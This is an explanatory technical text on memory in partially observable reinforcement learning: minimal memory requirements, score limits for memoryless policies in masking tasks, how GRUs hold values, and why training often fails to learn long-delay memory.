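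During the first wait, no two of the four histories are compatible, even though the expert does the same thing after all of them. Histories with different sides require different actions at the grasp, and histories with the same side but different slots require different actions at the placement. The robot therefore needs four memory states, or log₂ 4 = 2 bits, although it never chooses between more than two options at once. After the grasp, histories that differ only in the side require the same behaviour, so they merge, leaving two groups that take 1 bit to distinguish. After the placement, all the histories merge and the robot needs 0 bits.

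Suppose a screen shows the slot again just before the placement. Two histories that differ only in the slot will lead to different observations at that moment, so no continuation can follow both. The second condition then rules nothing out, and the histories are compatible as far back as the first showing. The robot can forget the slot and read it again later. In a small version of the task with the slot shown twice, the robot must remember 1 bit before the grasp and 0 bits after it.

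A network may not take advantage of this. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the expert's future actions. When the predictor was given no future observations, the network kept 2.06 bits before the grasp and 1.29 bits after it. With future observations included, it kept 1.12 bits before the grasp and 0.08 bits after.

A cue can also return without being displayed again. In another of their tasks, a robot lifts an object to weigh it and later needs the weight to choose both a side to grasp from and a slot. The arm sags again at the second lift, revealing the weight, so the memory requirement drops from 2 bits directly to 0 after the grasp decision. Messages can also repeat a cue. If the partner in Wu and Xiao's game announced its state at every step, the agent would not need to store it. The penalty on speaking is one reason the agent does need to.

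### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem concerns agents whose only internal memory is a single discrete code, written C_t. The agent updates the code by a fixed rule from the previous code, its last action and the new observation. Li and colleagues prove that the smallest H(C_t | x_t) with which such an agent can reproduce the expert exactly for the whole episode is

R_t = H(Γ_t | x_t) ≥ H(G_t | x_t)

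and that an agent using the groups themselves as its code, C_t = Γ_t, reaches this minimum at every step. The probabilities come from episodes in which the expert acts. The result holds under four conditions:

- For any observation, the expert has only finitely many ways of acting.
- The history determines how the expert acts, so the expert uses no private information that the agent never receives.
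- The measure of error is zero only when the agent's action probabilities match the expert's.
- Compatibility is transitive at every step: if p is compatible with q, and q with r, then p is compatible with r.

The proof works backwards from the last step. If two histories share an observation and a code, the agent takes the same action after both, and the same continuation leads it to the same new code. If the agent is always right, the two histories must be compatible, so its code must separate at least the groups in Γ_t. Storing only the current group is also enough, because the current group, the action and the next observation together determine the next group.

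Transitivity can fail because the rule compares two histories only on continuations that can follow both. Suppose p, q and r are equally likely, and whatever follows q can never follow p or r. Then q is compatible with both. Suppose also that p and r can lead to the same observation, after which the expert acts differently depending on which came first. Then p and r are incompatible. The agent can merge q with either one but can't merge all three, which leaves two memory states with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of 0.918 bits. The theorem gives no formula for such cases. Li and colleagues find the minimum either by searching through groupings of histories that stay consistent from step to step, which is practical only for small tasks, or by proving equal upper and lower bounds.

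A simple masked-value task avoids this difficulty. Transitivity is guaranteed if any two histories with the same observation and the same expert behaviour have the same possible continuations. In the button task, the next input is the same whichever symbol came first, so this condition holds. For tasks that are harder to work out by hand, Li and colleagues have released a program that does the calculation and checks the conditions. It requires that the designer can list every hidden value and that each value determines the sequence of observations.

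### Learned codes compared with the requirement

Li and colleagues trained robot policies in simulation to imitate an expert, using a code with 16 possible states and a small penalty on the information in it. Before measuring a code's size, they checked that the code and the observation together removed more than 90% of the uncertainty about Γ_t at the steps that require memory.

In one task, an object has one of M possible masses. The mass changes how the arm moves but never which action the expert chooses, so the robot needs zero bits of memory during the grasp. In a second task, a display shows one of M numbers. The expert grasps according to which quarter of the range the number falls in, and places according to which half, so the robot needs 2 bits before the grasp however large M is. For comparison, other networks were trained to identify the mass or number itself, with codes of up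 to 1,024 states.

| Task | Possible hidden values | Required bits | Code trained to imitate | Code trained to identify the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant mass | 4 to 512 | 0 | 0.00–0.10 | 2.25 rising to 8.71 |
| Displayed number | 32 to 512 | 2 | 2.00–2.03 | 4.82 rising to 7.49 |

The imitating codes stay close to the requirement as the number of hidden values grows to 512. The limit of 16 states doesn't explain this, because 16 states can hold 4 bits and the code used only 0.03 bits with 512 masses. The penalty on information can't fully explain it either, because the code held only 0.10 bits without the penalty. Ordinary recurrent agents such as Wu and Xiao's have neither the penalty nor the small code, so there is no reason to expect them to stay as close to the requirement.

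Li and colleagues also tried tasks they had not designed. In the memory chain from the benchmark collection bsuite, the agent sees one, two or three bits, waits, and then sees a number that identifies which bit to repeat. The calculated memory requirement is zero while the bits are visible, all of the bits from the step when they disappear until the question appears, and one bit once it does. The length of the wait doesn't change the requirement. Across the unmodified chain and the Passive T-Maze, the agent learned a sufficient code and succeeded at least 99% of the time in 87 of 192 runs, and all 87 matched the requirement halfway through the wait.

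Li and colleagues acknowledge that this match is less impressive than it sounds. By the middle of the wait, the agent has seen nothing that varies between episodes except the bits themselves, so any code sufficient for the task must hold exactly the required amount of information. The result does show that the calculation applies to other people's tasks and that some networks acquire the information. The robot tasks test whether a network leaves out irrelevant information, because they contain plenty of it.

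### Why success does not show minimal memory

In the memory chain, an agent needs only one bit once the question appears. The successful runs, which answered almost every question correctly, still held 1.91 bits on average at that point when there were two bits to remember, and 2.69 when there were three. The question appears only at the last step, so the penalty gave the agents little incentive to discard the bits they no longer needed.

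In the task where the mass was irrelevant, Li and colleagues gave the agents a second memory code, used only to identify the mass. The agents succeeded in 90–97% of episodes while this code held 4.1 to 6.0 bits that the task did not require. A high success rate therefore does not put an upper limit on how much information the agents carried in memory.

To claim that a memory is minimal, an experimenter has to measure the excess. For a code that holds enough, this is

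H(C_t | x_t) − H(Γ_t | x_t) = H(C_t | Γ_t, x_t)

which is the information left in the code once one knows the observation and everything the agent needed to keep. A small code proves nothing by itself. An agent that has forgotten everything has a code of zero bits, and one that keeps the value in its pose can also have a small code.

The excess can come from details that a designer is unlikely to think of as information. In the two-cue task with a second wait of 20 steps, Li and colleagues added a training objective that rewarded the network for predicting the expert's later actions. During the second wait, where 1 bit is enough, the resulting codes held 2.14 bits. Part of the excess was information about the object's starting position, which varied by up to two centimetres and slightly changed the expert's later movements. When they fixed the starting position and trained again, the excess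 fell from 1.16 bits to 0.23. Removing such irrelevant variation from the task allows a closer comparison between a network's memory and the requirement.

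## How well an agent without memory can score

A network can score perfectly while storing far more than a task requires, but a network that stores nothing has a maximum score, which the experimenter can calculate before training. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, note that a memoryless policy is in general suboptimal when observations are incomplete. For a masked value, a short proof shows exactly how far below optimal such a policy scores.

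### The proof

Let s take K possible values with probabilities p(s), and consider any step t after the mask begins. The agent may choose at random, so its action is

a_t = f(x_t, n_t)

where x_t is the current input, n_t is a random number that the agent draws afresh at that step, and f can be any function. Assume that x_t is independent of s, and that n_t is independent of x_t and s together. Assume also that, for any given input, each value of s calls for a different action, g(s, x_t).

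1. Since x_t is independent of s, and n_t is independent of both, the pair (x_t, n_t) is independent of s.
2. The agent computes its action from that pair alone, so the action is independent of s too. Their mutual information, I(a_t; s), which is the number of bits that one gives about the other, is zero.
3. The same holds among episodes that share a particular input x. In those episodes the agent picks each action a with some probability q(a | x), whatever s was.
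4. The probability of a correct action on input x is therefore Σ_s p(s) · q(g(s, x) | x).
5. Different values call for different actions, so the q terms in this sum add up to at most 1. The sum can't exceed the largest p(s).
6. Since this is true of every input, it is true on average.

A memoryless policy can match s at most as often as the most common value of s occurs. If s has K equally likely values, this limit is 1/K. An agent reaches the limit by always acting as if the most common value had appeared.

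The proof needs step 3 as well as step 2 because an agent's action can have zero mutual information with the state even when its memory is perfect. In Wu and Xiao's game, the context is equally likely to shift the correct own-state action by 0, 1 or 2, so over many episodes a perfect agent takes each action a third of the time, whatever its state. An experimenter who compared actions with states and ignored the context would find no relationship and might conclude that the agents had forgotten. The right measure is I(a_t; s | x_t), the information that the action gives about the state once the input is known. After the mask, it is log₂ 3 bits for a perfect agent and zero for a memoryless agent.

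### What breaks when an assumption fails

If later inputs reveal something about s, the limit rises to the probability of the most likely value of s given the input, averaged over inputs. For example, with the faulty mask that zeroes the input units for the circle and the square but leaves the triangle's unit on, a memoryless agent can recognise every triangle and guess between the other two symbols, so it can be right 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of the time. If a trained memoryless agent clearly beats 1/K, that is therefore evidence of a leak, or of something outside the network carrying the information.

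Many designs include the agent's own last action in its next input, and this leak is easy to overlook. In the communication game, the correct own-state action goes up by one at each step and returns to 0 after 2, so a feedforward network that could see its last action could be right at all ten steps by adding one, with no hidden state. Wu and Xiao prevent this by leaving past actions out of the observation.

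The random number has to be fresh because an agent that keeps its random number has a memory, even if it drew the number without any knowledge of the symbol s. Suppose an agent draws n once and keeps it, takes action (s + n) mod 3 at the start, and later sees which action it took. It can't infer anything about s from the action alone, but it can work out s exactly from the action and n.

The proof also covers only a single choice. If the button task let the agent press at every step from t = 1 to t = 9 and counted any correct press as a success, an agent pressing at random would succeed with probability 1 − (2/3)⁹, about 97%. An agent that could see the clock could try the three buttons in turn and always succeed. The designer can prevent this by ending the episode at the first press, or by scoring every press separately, as the communication game does.

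### The limit over ten steps

In the communication game, one certain step and nine guesses limit a memoryless agent with no other carrier to an average of 0.40 on the own-state action. Other ways of scoring the same game have other limits. If a step counts only when both of an agent's actions are correct, the agent succeeds with probability 1/3 at t = 0, when it must guess its partner's state, and 1/9 afterwards. That averages 0.133. Wu and Xiao report how their recurrent agents did on each measure, with messages and with silence in their place:

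| Score over ten steps | Memoryless limit, no messages | Recurrent agents, no messages | Recurrent agents, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-state action | 0.400 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Partner-state action | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.911 |
| Average of the two | 0.367 | 0.654 | 0.943 |
| Both correct | 0.133 | 0.325 | 0.900 |

Without messages, the recurrent agents score at chance on the partner's state, even though their hidden state holds 128 numbers. Nothing they have received depends on the partner's state, so the proof applies to their whole history as well as to a memoryless agent's current input.

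The 0.40 figure includes one step that requires no memory, so an experimenter should also report accuracy for the masked steps alone, where the limit is 1/3. An agent with no information will usually score slightly above or below 1/3 by chance. Over 10,000 independent guesses, its score will fall between about 0.324 and 0.343 in 95% of tests.

### Longer windows and larger networks

Some agents have no hidden state but see the last k inputs at once. Kaelbling, in *Finite-history-window Approach*, describes this as a way to restore the Markov property, meaning that what the agent sees is again enough to act well. Lin and Mitchell used a fixed window to learn pole balancing, and McCallum built a system whose window varied in width. Agents for Atari video games commonly receive four consecutive frames, and Tao and colleagues note that researchers usually treat these as full information. A short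 window works well when the missing information is recent, such as a ball's speed.

A masked value is only in the input at t = 0. At step t, a window of k inputs reaches back to step t − k + 1, so it contains the value only while t is at most k − 1. After that, every input in the window is independent of s, and the proof applies to the whole window as it did to a single input. An agent in the communication game can therefore be certain of its own-state action for k steps and must guess for the other 10 − k:

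| Inputs visible at once (k) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on own-state action, averaged over ten steps | 0.400 | 0.467 | 0.667 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| Limit on the button press at t = 9 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |

With a window of nine inputs, an agent could average 93% in the communication game and still only guess its state at the last step. Plotting accuracy at each step would reveal this, because accuracy would drop to 1/3 once the delay exceeded the window. The window must also exclude past actions, or the agent can pass the value from one action to the next indefinitely.

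Making a feedforward network wider or deeper doesn't change the limit, because the proof allowed f to be any function. More layers perform more computation on the input, but identical inputs still produce identical outputs.

A larger network can still help an agent get closer to its limit. Tao and colleagues tried widths of 32, 64 and 256 units on a simulated walking body with its positions hidden, and found that wider networks scored higher, with diminishing gains. Walking is a hard control problem even with complete information, so a larger network can still improve how the agent controls the body. In the communication game, a larger feedforward network might learn the remainder arithmetic better and rise from 0.38 to 0.40, but no higher.

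### What randomised policies gain

The classical results on memoryless policies concern tasks in which an action also changes what happens next. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that earns R is different in each state. A reward n steps in the future is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The figures in the last column use R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

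| Policy | Total discounted payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Alternates the two actions | at worst −R + γR/(1 − γ) | 8 |
| Picks either action with probability 1/2 | 0 on average | 0 |
| Always takes the same action | at best R − γR/(1 − γ) | −8 |

An agent that always takes the same action soon gets stuck in the state where that action is wrong. Choosing at random lets it leave that state. The gap between any two rows grows without limit as R increases, so hiding a single distinction can lower the score by an arbitrarily large amount, and randomising can recover an arbitrarily large amount without recovering everything. Alternating does better still, but Singh and colleagues exclude it from memoryless policies because the agent has to keep track of time. If the input includes a clock, as in the communication game, a memoryless agent can read the time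 from its input.

An agent without memory gains nothing by randomising in a well-made masking task, because it has one chance at each choice and can't get stuck. If the K possible answers are equally likely, a random guess and a fixed answer both succeed with probability 1/K. If they aren't, randomising lowers the score. For example, when three symbols start 80%, 10% and 10% of episodes, an agent that guesses in those proportions is right 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time, while one that always picks the most common symbol is right 80% of the time. Using the random guesser as the baseline would therefore underestimate how well an agent without memory can score.

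Finding the best memoryless policy for a partially observable task is hard in general. Littman proved in 1994 that the problem is NP-complete for policies that do not randomise, so no known method solves every case quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) shows that the problem is still at least as hard as any problem in NP when policies can randomise. This is true even for an agent that sees nothing and chooses every action with the same fixed probabilities. The proof converts a network of points into a decision problem, so that the size of the largest group of points with no two connected can be calculated from the best achievable score. Finding that size is already known to be NP-hard.

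A trained memoryless agent may therefore score well below the best memoryless policy. This doesn't matter in a masking task, because the proof gives the limit without a search. In a task too complicated for such a calculation, a low score from one memoryless agent is weaker evidence that the task needs memory. Kaelbling (1996) warns that even the best memoryless policy can do very badly, and gives the example of an agent that would take infinitely many steps on average to find a printer if it didn't randomise. But *Learning Policies with External Memory* observes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks, and that the choice of learning algorithm matters. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the current observation, often does poorly in such tasks. Singh and colleagues point out that it also looks for a policy that doesn't randomise. An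 actor-critic learner is a safer choice for the baseline because it can learn action probabilities directly.

### Comparing three agents

Training a memoryless agent is useful even when the limit is known, because the code may differ from the task the designer intended, which is what the calculation describes. If the agent scores above the limit, there is a mistake in the code or the reasoning. The recurrent agent then needs to beat the memoryless agent's score. Another agent, which sees the value at every step, shows how well an agent could do without having to remember it.

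Tao and colleagues use this comparison to check for memory improvability, taking the least-informed agent's score as the floor and the better-informed agent's score as the ceiling. Their version of Bakker's T-maze keeps the rewards of 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one. An agent that remembers the cue therefore gets 4 at the junction, while a memoryless agent averages 1.95. Discounting reduces both values by the same factor.

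The main comparison covered eleven tasks, including mazes, simulated bodies and a version of Battleship, with 30 training runs for each agent. Across these tasks, all three memory-based methods scored higher than the memoryless agent and lower than the better-informed one. The comparison excluded a larger maze that none of the three methods could cope with. That maze was also hard to explore and offered few rewards, so a low score on it would have been weak evidence about memory.

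The ceiling should include only information that the agent could have remembered. In Tao and colleagues' Battleship, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. An agent with a perfect memory would know the result of every shot so far, but not where the remaining ships are, so a ceiling measured by showing it the ships would be unreachable. Similarly, in the communication game, an agent that saw the partner's state from the start could get every partner-state action right, while one that waits for the first message can average at most 0.933. Wu and Xiao calculate that messages close 86.6% of the gap between silence and a perfect score. If the ceiling is 0.933 instead, messages close about 96% of the gap.

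When the masked input is the agent's own state, a comparison with agents that see their state at every step would help explain the 2.5% of actions that the recurrent agents got wrong. If the agents that always see their state made as many errors, there would be no reason to attribute any of the recurrent agents' errors to memory.

The three agents should differ as little as possible in other respects. Tao and colleagues fix general settings, such as network width and the number of copies of the task that run in parallel, for each task, then tune the remaining settings separately for each agent. On the T-maze, they tried 24 combinations of two settings for both the memoryless and the recurrent agent, with five runs per combination. They gave each agent a million steps of training and repeated its best combination in 30 runs. The best learning rate for the recurrent agent was ten times that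 of the memoryless one, so using one rate for both would have handicapped at least one of them.

Poor tuning can reverse a conclusion about whether memory helps. Results from an earlier benchmark, POPGym, suggested that memory doesn't help in games such as Battleship, but Tao and colleagues found a clear benefit there. They attribute such discrepancies to differences in tuning and testing, and note that many earlier studies kept the default settings.

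In their own comparison, they add the previous action to the input of the memory-based agents only, a difference that would matter in a masking task. Adding it to the memoryless agent's input as well would make the inputs equal, but could cause the leak described above. Where past actions can reveal the value, the experimenter should withhold them from every agent.

The type of network can also distort the comparison. In several of their tasks, Tao and colleagues gave the better-informed agent a recurrent network because it learned better that way, even when it had nothing to remember. If only the masked agent is recurrent, its advantage over a feedforward agent may come partly from that general benefit. Training both kinds of network with the value visible and with it masked separates the two effects. If the feedforward network does well with the value visible but falls to 1/K under the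 mask, it failed for lack of memory. The difference between the recurrent network's two scores shows how much the mask reduces its performance.

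## How a recurrent network holds the value, and when training fails

If a recurrent network scores no better under the mask than a memoryless agent, it may be unable to hold the value for that long, or training may have failed to find weights that hold it. The score is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an experimenter needs to know how a hidden state carries a value from step to step and why training often fails to produce one that does.

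### One value's path through a GRU

A GRU like those in Wu and Xiao's agents works out a candidate for its new hidden state and mixes it with the old one. In *Simplified Minimal Gated Unit Variations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) the equations are

z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)

r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)

h̃_t = tanh(W x_t + U(r_t ⊙ h_{t-1}) + b)

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t-1} + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

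The W and U terms are matrices of learned weights, and the b terms are learned constants. The function σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, tanh maps it into −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The update gate z_t sets how much of each unit the candidate h̃_t replaces. The reset gate r_t sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014) explains that when r_t is close to 0, the unit behaves as if it were reading the first input of a sequence.

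Some sources define the update gate the other way round. In *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), it controls how much of the new state is a copy of the old one. Anyone who inspects gate values needs to know which convention the software uses, because under the wrong one a gate that preserves the value looks like one that erases it.

Suppose the button task opens with a square, so that x_0 contains (0, 1, 0), and the hidden state starts at zero. Take a unit whose candidate has a weight of 2 from the square's input and no other weights. Its candidate is tanh(2) = 0.96 after a square and 0 after a circle or a triangle. The unit's update gate must be open at t = 0 to store this value and nearly closed afterwards to keep it. The mask can control the gate, because exactly one of the three symbol inputs is on at t = 0 and none is on later. With a constant of −4.6 and a weight of 9.2 from each symbol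 input, the gate is at 0.99 on the first step and 0.01 on every later step.

To read the value out at t = 9 in the button task, the output layer only needs a positive weight from the square's unit to the square's button. In Wu and Xiao's game, the agent has to combine its state with the context and the clock at every step, which a weighted sum of separate units can't do. But other units, with gates that stay open, can detect combinations. Three storage units and 27 detectors, one for each combination of state, context and time modulo 3, are enough to get every own-state action right. Each agent has 128 units, so there was little doubt that the network could hold the value.

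### Fading and latching

A gate that is nearly closed still lets a little through. If the candidate contains no information about the symbol, a unit that replaces 10% of its content per step keeps 0.9⁹ = 0.39 of the original trace after nine steps. One that replaces 1% keeps 0.99⁹ = 0.91. After 100 steps the figures are 0.00003 and 0.37. (With small random weights, the gates sit near 0.5, so an untrained network's directly copied trace shrinks to 0.002 in nine steps.)

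A faded trace can still be usable. If nothing else changes the unit, 39% of the original value is easy to tell from zero, and a larger output weight compensates for the fading. The value becomes harder to recover when messages or scenery change the same unit by similar amounts.

A latch keeps its value from fading by regenerating it at each step. The simplest example is a unit that excites itself, h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1}). Started at 0.1, it goes through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94 and settles near +0.96. Started at −0.1, it settles near −0.96. Zero is also a resting point, but any small push moves the unit away from it. One such unit stores one bit, so storing one of three symbols takes at least two units.

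*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) analyses this kind of unit. The unit has two stable values whenever its self-weight is above 1, and a disturbance that stays below a certain threshold cannot change the unit's sign, however long it lasts. The threshold is about 0.53 for a self-weight of 2, and it rises as the self-weight increases.

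A GRU unit can act as a latch while its gate is nearly closed. Suppose its candidate is tanh(2h_{t-1}) and its current value is 0.96. The candidate is then also 0.96, so replacing 10% of the unit's value with the candidate at each step leaves it at 0.96 indefinitely.

A network can also hold a value in a pattern that changes over time, so the units that encode it at t = 3 may encode it differently at t = 7. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the robot tasks, trained agents on mazes and video games and let them keep their hidden state over repeated episodes of the same task. The hidden states of simple recurrent networks, GRUs and the newer Mamba all settled into closed loops, with different loops for different behaviours. When the researchers slightly changed a trained agent's state,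 it returned to its loop, whereas in networks with random weights small changes grew. Repeating the task helps to drive these loops, so they may not appear in a single ten-step episode.

### Why the learning signal weakens with delay

Training has to find such weights, and the usual method is backpropagation through time. The program runs the network through an episode, measures the error at the end, and works backwards to find how a small change in each weight would have changed that error. For the button task, the effect of the first hidden state on the final error C is a product:

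∂C/∂h_0 = ∂C/∂h_9 × ∂h_9/∂h_8 × … × ∂h_1/∂h_0

Each factor after the first measures how strongly one hidden state affects the next. If the factors are below 1, the product shrinks exponentially with the delay. The table shows this calculation for the units above, ignoring any effect through the gates.

| Unit | Value left after 9 steps | Learning signal passed back over 9 steps | Over 100 steps |
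|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces 10% per step with unrelated content | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.00003 |
| Replaces 1% per step with unrelated content | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Latch, h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1}) | all | 0.0000001 | about 10⁻⁷⁸ |
| Latch behind a gate that replaces 10% | all | 0.46 | 0.0002 |
| Latch behind a gate that replaces 1% | all | 0.93 | 0.43 |

The plain latch holds its value but passes back almost no error signal. Near 0.96 the curve of tanh(2h) is almost flat, with a slope of 0.17, so each step cuts any small change to about a sixth of its size. This protects the value from noise, but it also means that the error at t = 9 gives almost no information about how the first step should change. Bengio and colleagues prove that the signal tends to zero as the delay grows in any network that stores information in stable states which noise can't dislodge. The signal also tends to zero in the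 table's gated latches, but more slowly.

They describe the resulting problem with two modules, one that detects an event and one that has to store it. Before the second module can store anything, the first module's output barely affects the final error, so the first module gets little training signal. Once the second module stores reliably, the signal fades as it passes back through time, so the first module is still hard to train. Meanwhile, errors that depend on recent inputs dominate the weight changes.

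Their experiment used a single self-exciting neuron with three trainable inputs at the start and noise for the rest of the sequence. With 20 steps, training rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or the initial self-weight was small. It also succeeded less often as sequences got longer. They say learning is still possible, and if training starts with short sequences, the neuron's weights quickly reach the right region.

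El Hihi and Bengio, in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, trained a plain recurrent network to recognise a pattern in the first three inputs and report it at the end of a noisy sequence of 10 to 100 steps. They point out that some set of weights would have classified every training sequence perfectly, but training didn't reliably find it. Adding units that change on slower time scales, which gives the signal a path with fewer steps, substantially reduced the errors.

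If the factors in the product are above 1, the signal explodes instead. *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) proposes capping the size of the signal when it explodes and adding a soft constraint to stop it from vanishing.

Wu and Xiao's game largely avoids the problem because the state matters again at the next step. A network that has learned to keep the state for one step can then learn to keep it for longer. The button task gives no signal until t = 9.

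### Beliefs in the hidden state

What a network should hold is clearest in terms of the belief, the probability b(s) of each possible state s given the history. After an action a and a new observation o′, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(o′ | s′) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / C

where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′, O(o′ | s′) is the probability of seeing o′ in s′, and C makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The sum predicts where the environment has moved, and the O term corrects the prediction using what the agent sees. In the button task the symbol never changes and the later inputs are equally likely whichever symbol came first, so from t = 1 onwards the best update is simply to copy the belief about the symbol.

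The belief depends only on the previous belief and the latest action and observation, just as a hidden state depends on the previous hidden state and the latest input. Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether trained networks come to encode the belief. They used Bakker's T-maze with corridors of 50 and 100 squares and trained five kinds of recurrent cell by Q-learning: the LSTM, the GRU, a simplified GRU called the minimal gated unit (MGU), and two bistable cells (BRC and nBRC), whose units can latch as described above. They made the random exploratory moves go right half the time so that poor exploration wouldn't prevent learning. During training they repeatedly estimated the mutual information between hidden state and belief, using a second neural network that gives a lower bound on it.

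Mutual information and return rose together. With 50 squares, the correlation between them was 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return. The LSTM performed poorly and had clearly less information about the belief than the other cells. With 100 squares, the correlation was 0.53. The GRU also performed poorly, and its mutual information rose more slowly than that of the remaining cells. The pattern also held in a maze where the agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time, and in a task where the agent had to climb a mountain using noisy altitude readings.

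The next experiment added irrelevant variables that drifted at random and that the agent could partly observe. As a GRU learned the 50-square maze, its hidden state came to carry more information about the maze and less about the irrelevant variables. Both trends continued long after the agent was acting optimally, so two agents with the same score can have quite different hidden states.

These results are weaker evidence about memory of the masked cue than they appear to be. In the 50-square maze, the belief covers 102 states (51 positions in each of two layouts), or 6.67 bits. The cue accounts for only one of those bits, so a network that tracked its position perfectly but forgot the cue could still have 5.67 bits, which is above the 5-bit mark. Position hardly matters for choosing an action in the corridor, where the agent should always go right, but Q-learning has to predict discounted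 reward, which depends on the remaining distance. For a masking test, it is better to measure information about the masked value separately.

Bakker's LSTM bridged 50 squares with a different learning procedure, so the results don't show that LSTMs can't. GRUs can also overcome the trouble at 100 squares. Li and colleagues trained a 128-unit GRU to imitate an expert in the Passive T-Maze, and it solved the maze at that length in seven of eight runs.

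### Why linear memory can be enough

The belief update multiplies and then normalises, so it isn't linear. Yet recurrent networks with a linear update, h_t = A h_{t-1} + φ(x_t), do well on many memory benchmarks and train faster because a computer can process the steps in parallel. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, explain this by working with the logarithm of the belief. If we drop the normalisation and let w_t be the list of log-scores for the states, the exact update becomes

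w_t = log(T exp(w_{t-1})) + ℓ_t

where T is the matrix of transition probabilities and ℓ_t lists the log-probability of the new observation in each state. Now suppose that every state leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one. Then T only reorders the entries of exp(w_{t-1}), the logarithm undoes the exponential, and

w_t = P w_{t-1} + ℓ_t

where P does the same reordering. This is linear, and exponentiating and normalising w_t gives back the exact belief. They extend the proof to any deterministic transitions, including those where several states lead to the same one, though the input function φ may then need several recent observations and the time step.

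In the button task, P changes nothing. The first observation gives the symbol the agent saw a far higher score than the other two. Later observations add the same amount to all three scores, so these three numbers hold the answer for as long as necessary. If the first look were unreliable and the agent got several, the scores would add up the evidence from each look.

When transitions are slightly random, with irregular jumps of probability proportional to a small ε, they use

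w_t = (1 − δ) P w_{t-1} + δ ℓ_t

This has the form of the GRU's mixing rule, with a fixed δ in place of the update gate. A smaller δ makes the filter keep old evidence for longer but respond more slowly to changes. If δ shrinks suitably as ε does, the filter's long-run error in identifying the current state falls to zero at a rate proportional to ε log(1/ε), which matches the best possible filter. The memory should therefore fade more slowly as the environment becomes more predictable, approaching no fading at all.

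A masking task has to rely on the first result, because the second depends on the states eventually producing different observations, which a good mask prevents.

Both theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Zhao and colleagues also trained agents on a ring of 12 positions. The agent saw only which of four beacons looked strongest, and it sometimes slipped or overshot when it moved. Agents with a fixed 12-number filter, built from knowledge of the ring, quickly scored well. A standard linear layer that had to learn its own memory needed 256 numbers to match a trainable 12-number version of the filter, and it still scored below the fixed filter.

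### How often training succeeds

Li and colleagues measured how often training finds a memory that is known to be possible. Their agents' 16-state code has enough states for every task below. The table shows how many runs out of eight learned the bsuite memory chain. A run counted as successful if the code held what the task required and the agent was right at least 99% of the time.

| Bits to remember | Training | Delay 10 | Delay 30 | Delay 100 |
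|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imitation only | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | With future-behaviour supervision | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | Imitation only | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | With future-behaviour supervision | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | Imitation only | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | With future-behaviour supervision | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The required memory doesn't grow with the delay, so the decline from left to right reflects the difficulty of learning. Future-behaviour supervision adds an output that the experimenters remove after training. At each step, this output predicts from the current code and observation what the expert will do at a randomly chosen later step. During training, dropping the cue therefore causes an error almost at once, so the learning signal no longer has to travel back from the final choice.

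It helped most with one bit, probably because the final action is then settled as soon as the cue appears, whereas with two or three bits it depends on a question the agent hasn't seen yet, and predicting the action is a poor way to learn all the bits.

In the robot task with two cues, both later actions are fixed from the start. Across five versions of this task with different waits and numbers of hidden values, 36 of 40 runs with the supervision learned a sufficient memory, compared with 6 of 40 for the best variants without it. When the robot worked from camera images and had to wait 20 steps, the supervision raised the number of runs with sufficient memory from zero to six out of eight, and the average success rate from 8% to 57%.

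Only 3 of 40 runs succeeded when the code was trained to copy the internal state of a network that could see the whole history. Such a network can look back at the cue when it needs to, so its state during the wait may not contain the cue.

In the Passive T-Maze, the supervision raised the number of successful runs at length 50 from zero to five out of eight, but all eight runs at length 100 still failed. The supervision also caused the 1.16-bit excess in the two-cue robot task. That excess fell to 0.17 bits when the experimenters phased the supervision out between 60% and 80% of the way through training.

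### Separating "can't hold it" from "didn't learn it"

A failed run is therefore weak evidence against an architecture. Several checks help to find out what went wrong.

- Shorten the delay and leave the network alone. If it learns the task with a delay of 3 and fails with 30, it has room for the value, and the difficulty lies in learning to keep it or in fading. Starting with short delays may also help training, though this is not guaranteed: it helped Bengio and colleagues' neuron, but Li and colleagues found that it made their results worse.
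- Look for weights that work. For a small task an experimenter can often write them down, as with the storage units above, or prove that they exist. This settles the question of capacity without any training.
- Reward the agent for the value at every step, or add future-behaviour supervision, and then remove the extra signal. If the same network now holds the value unaided, it always could.
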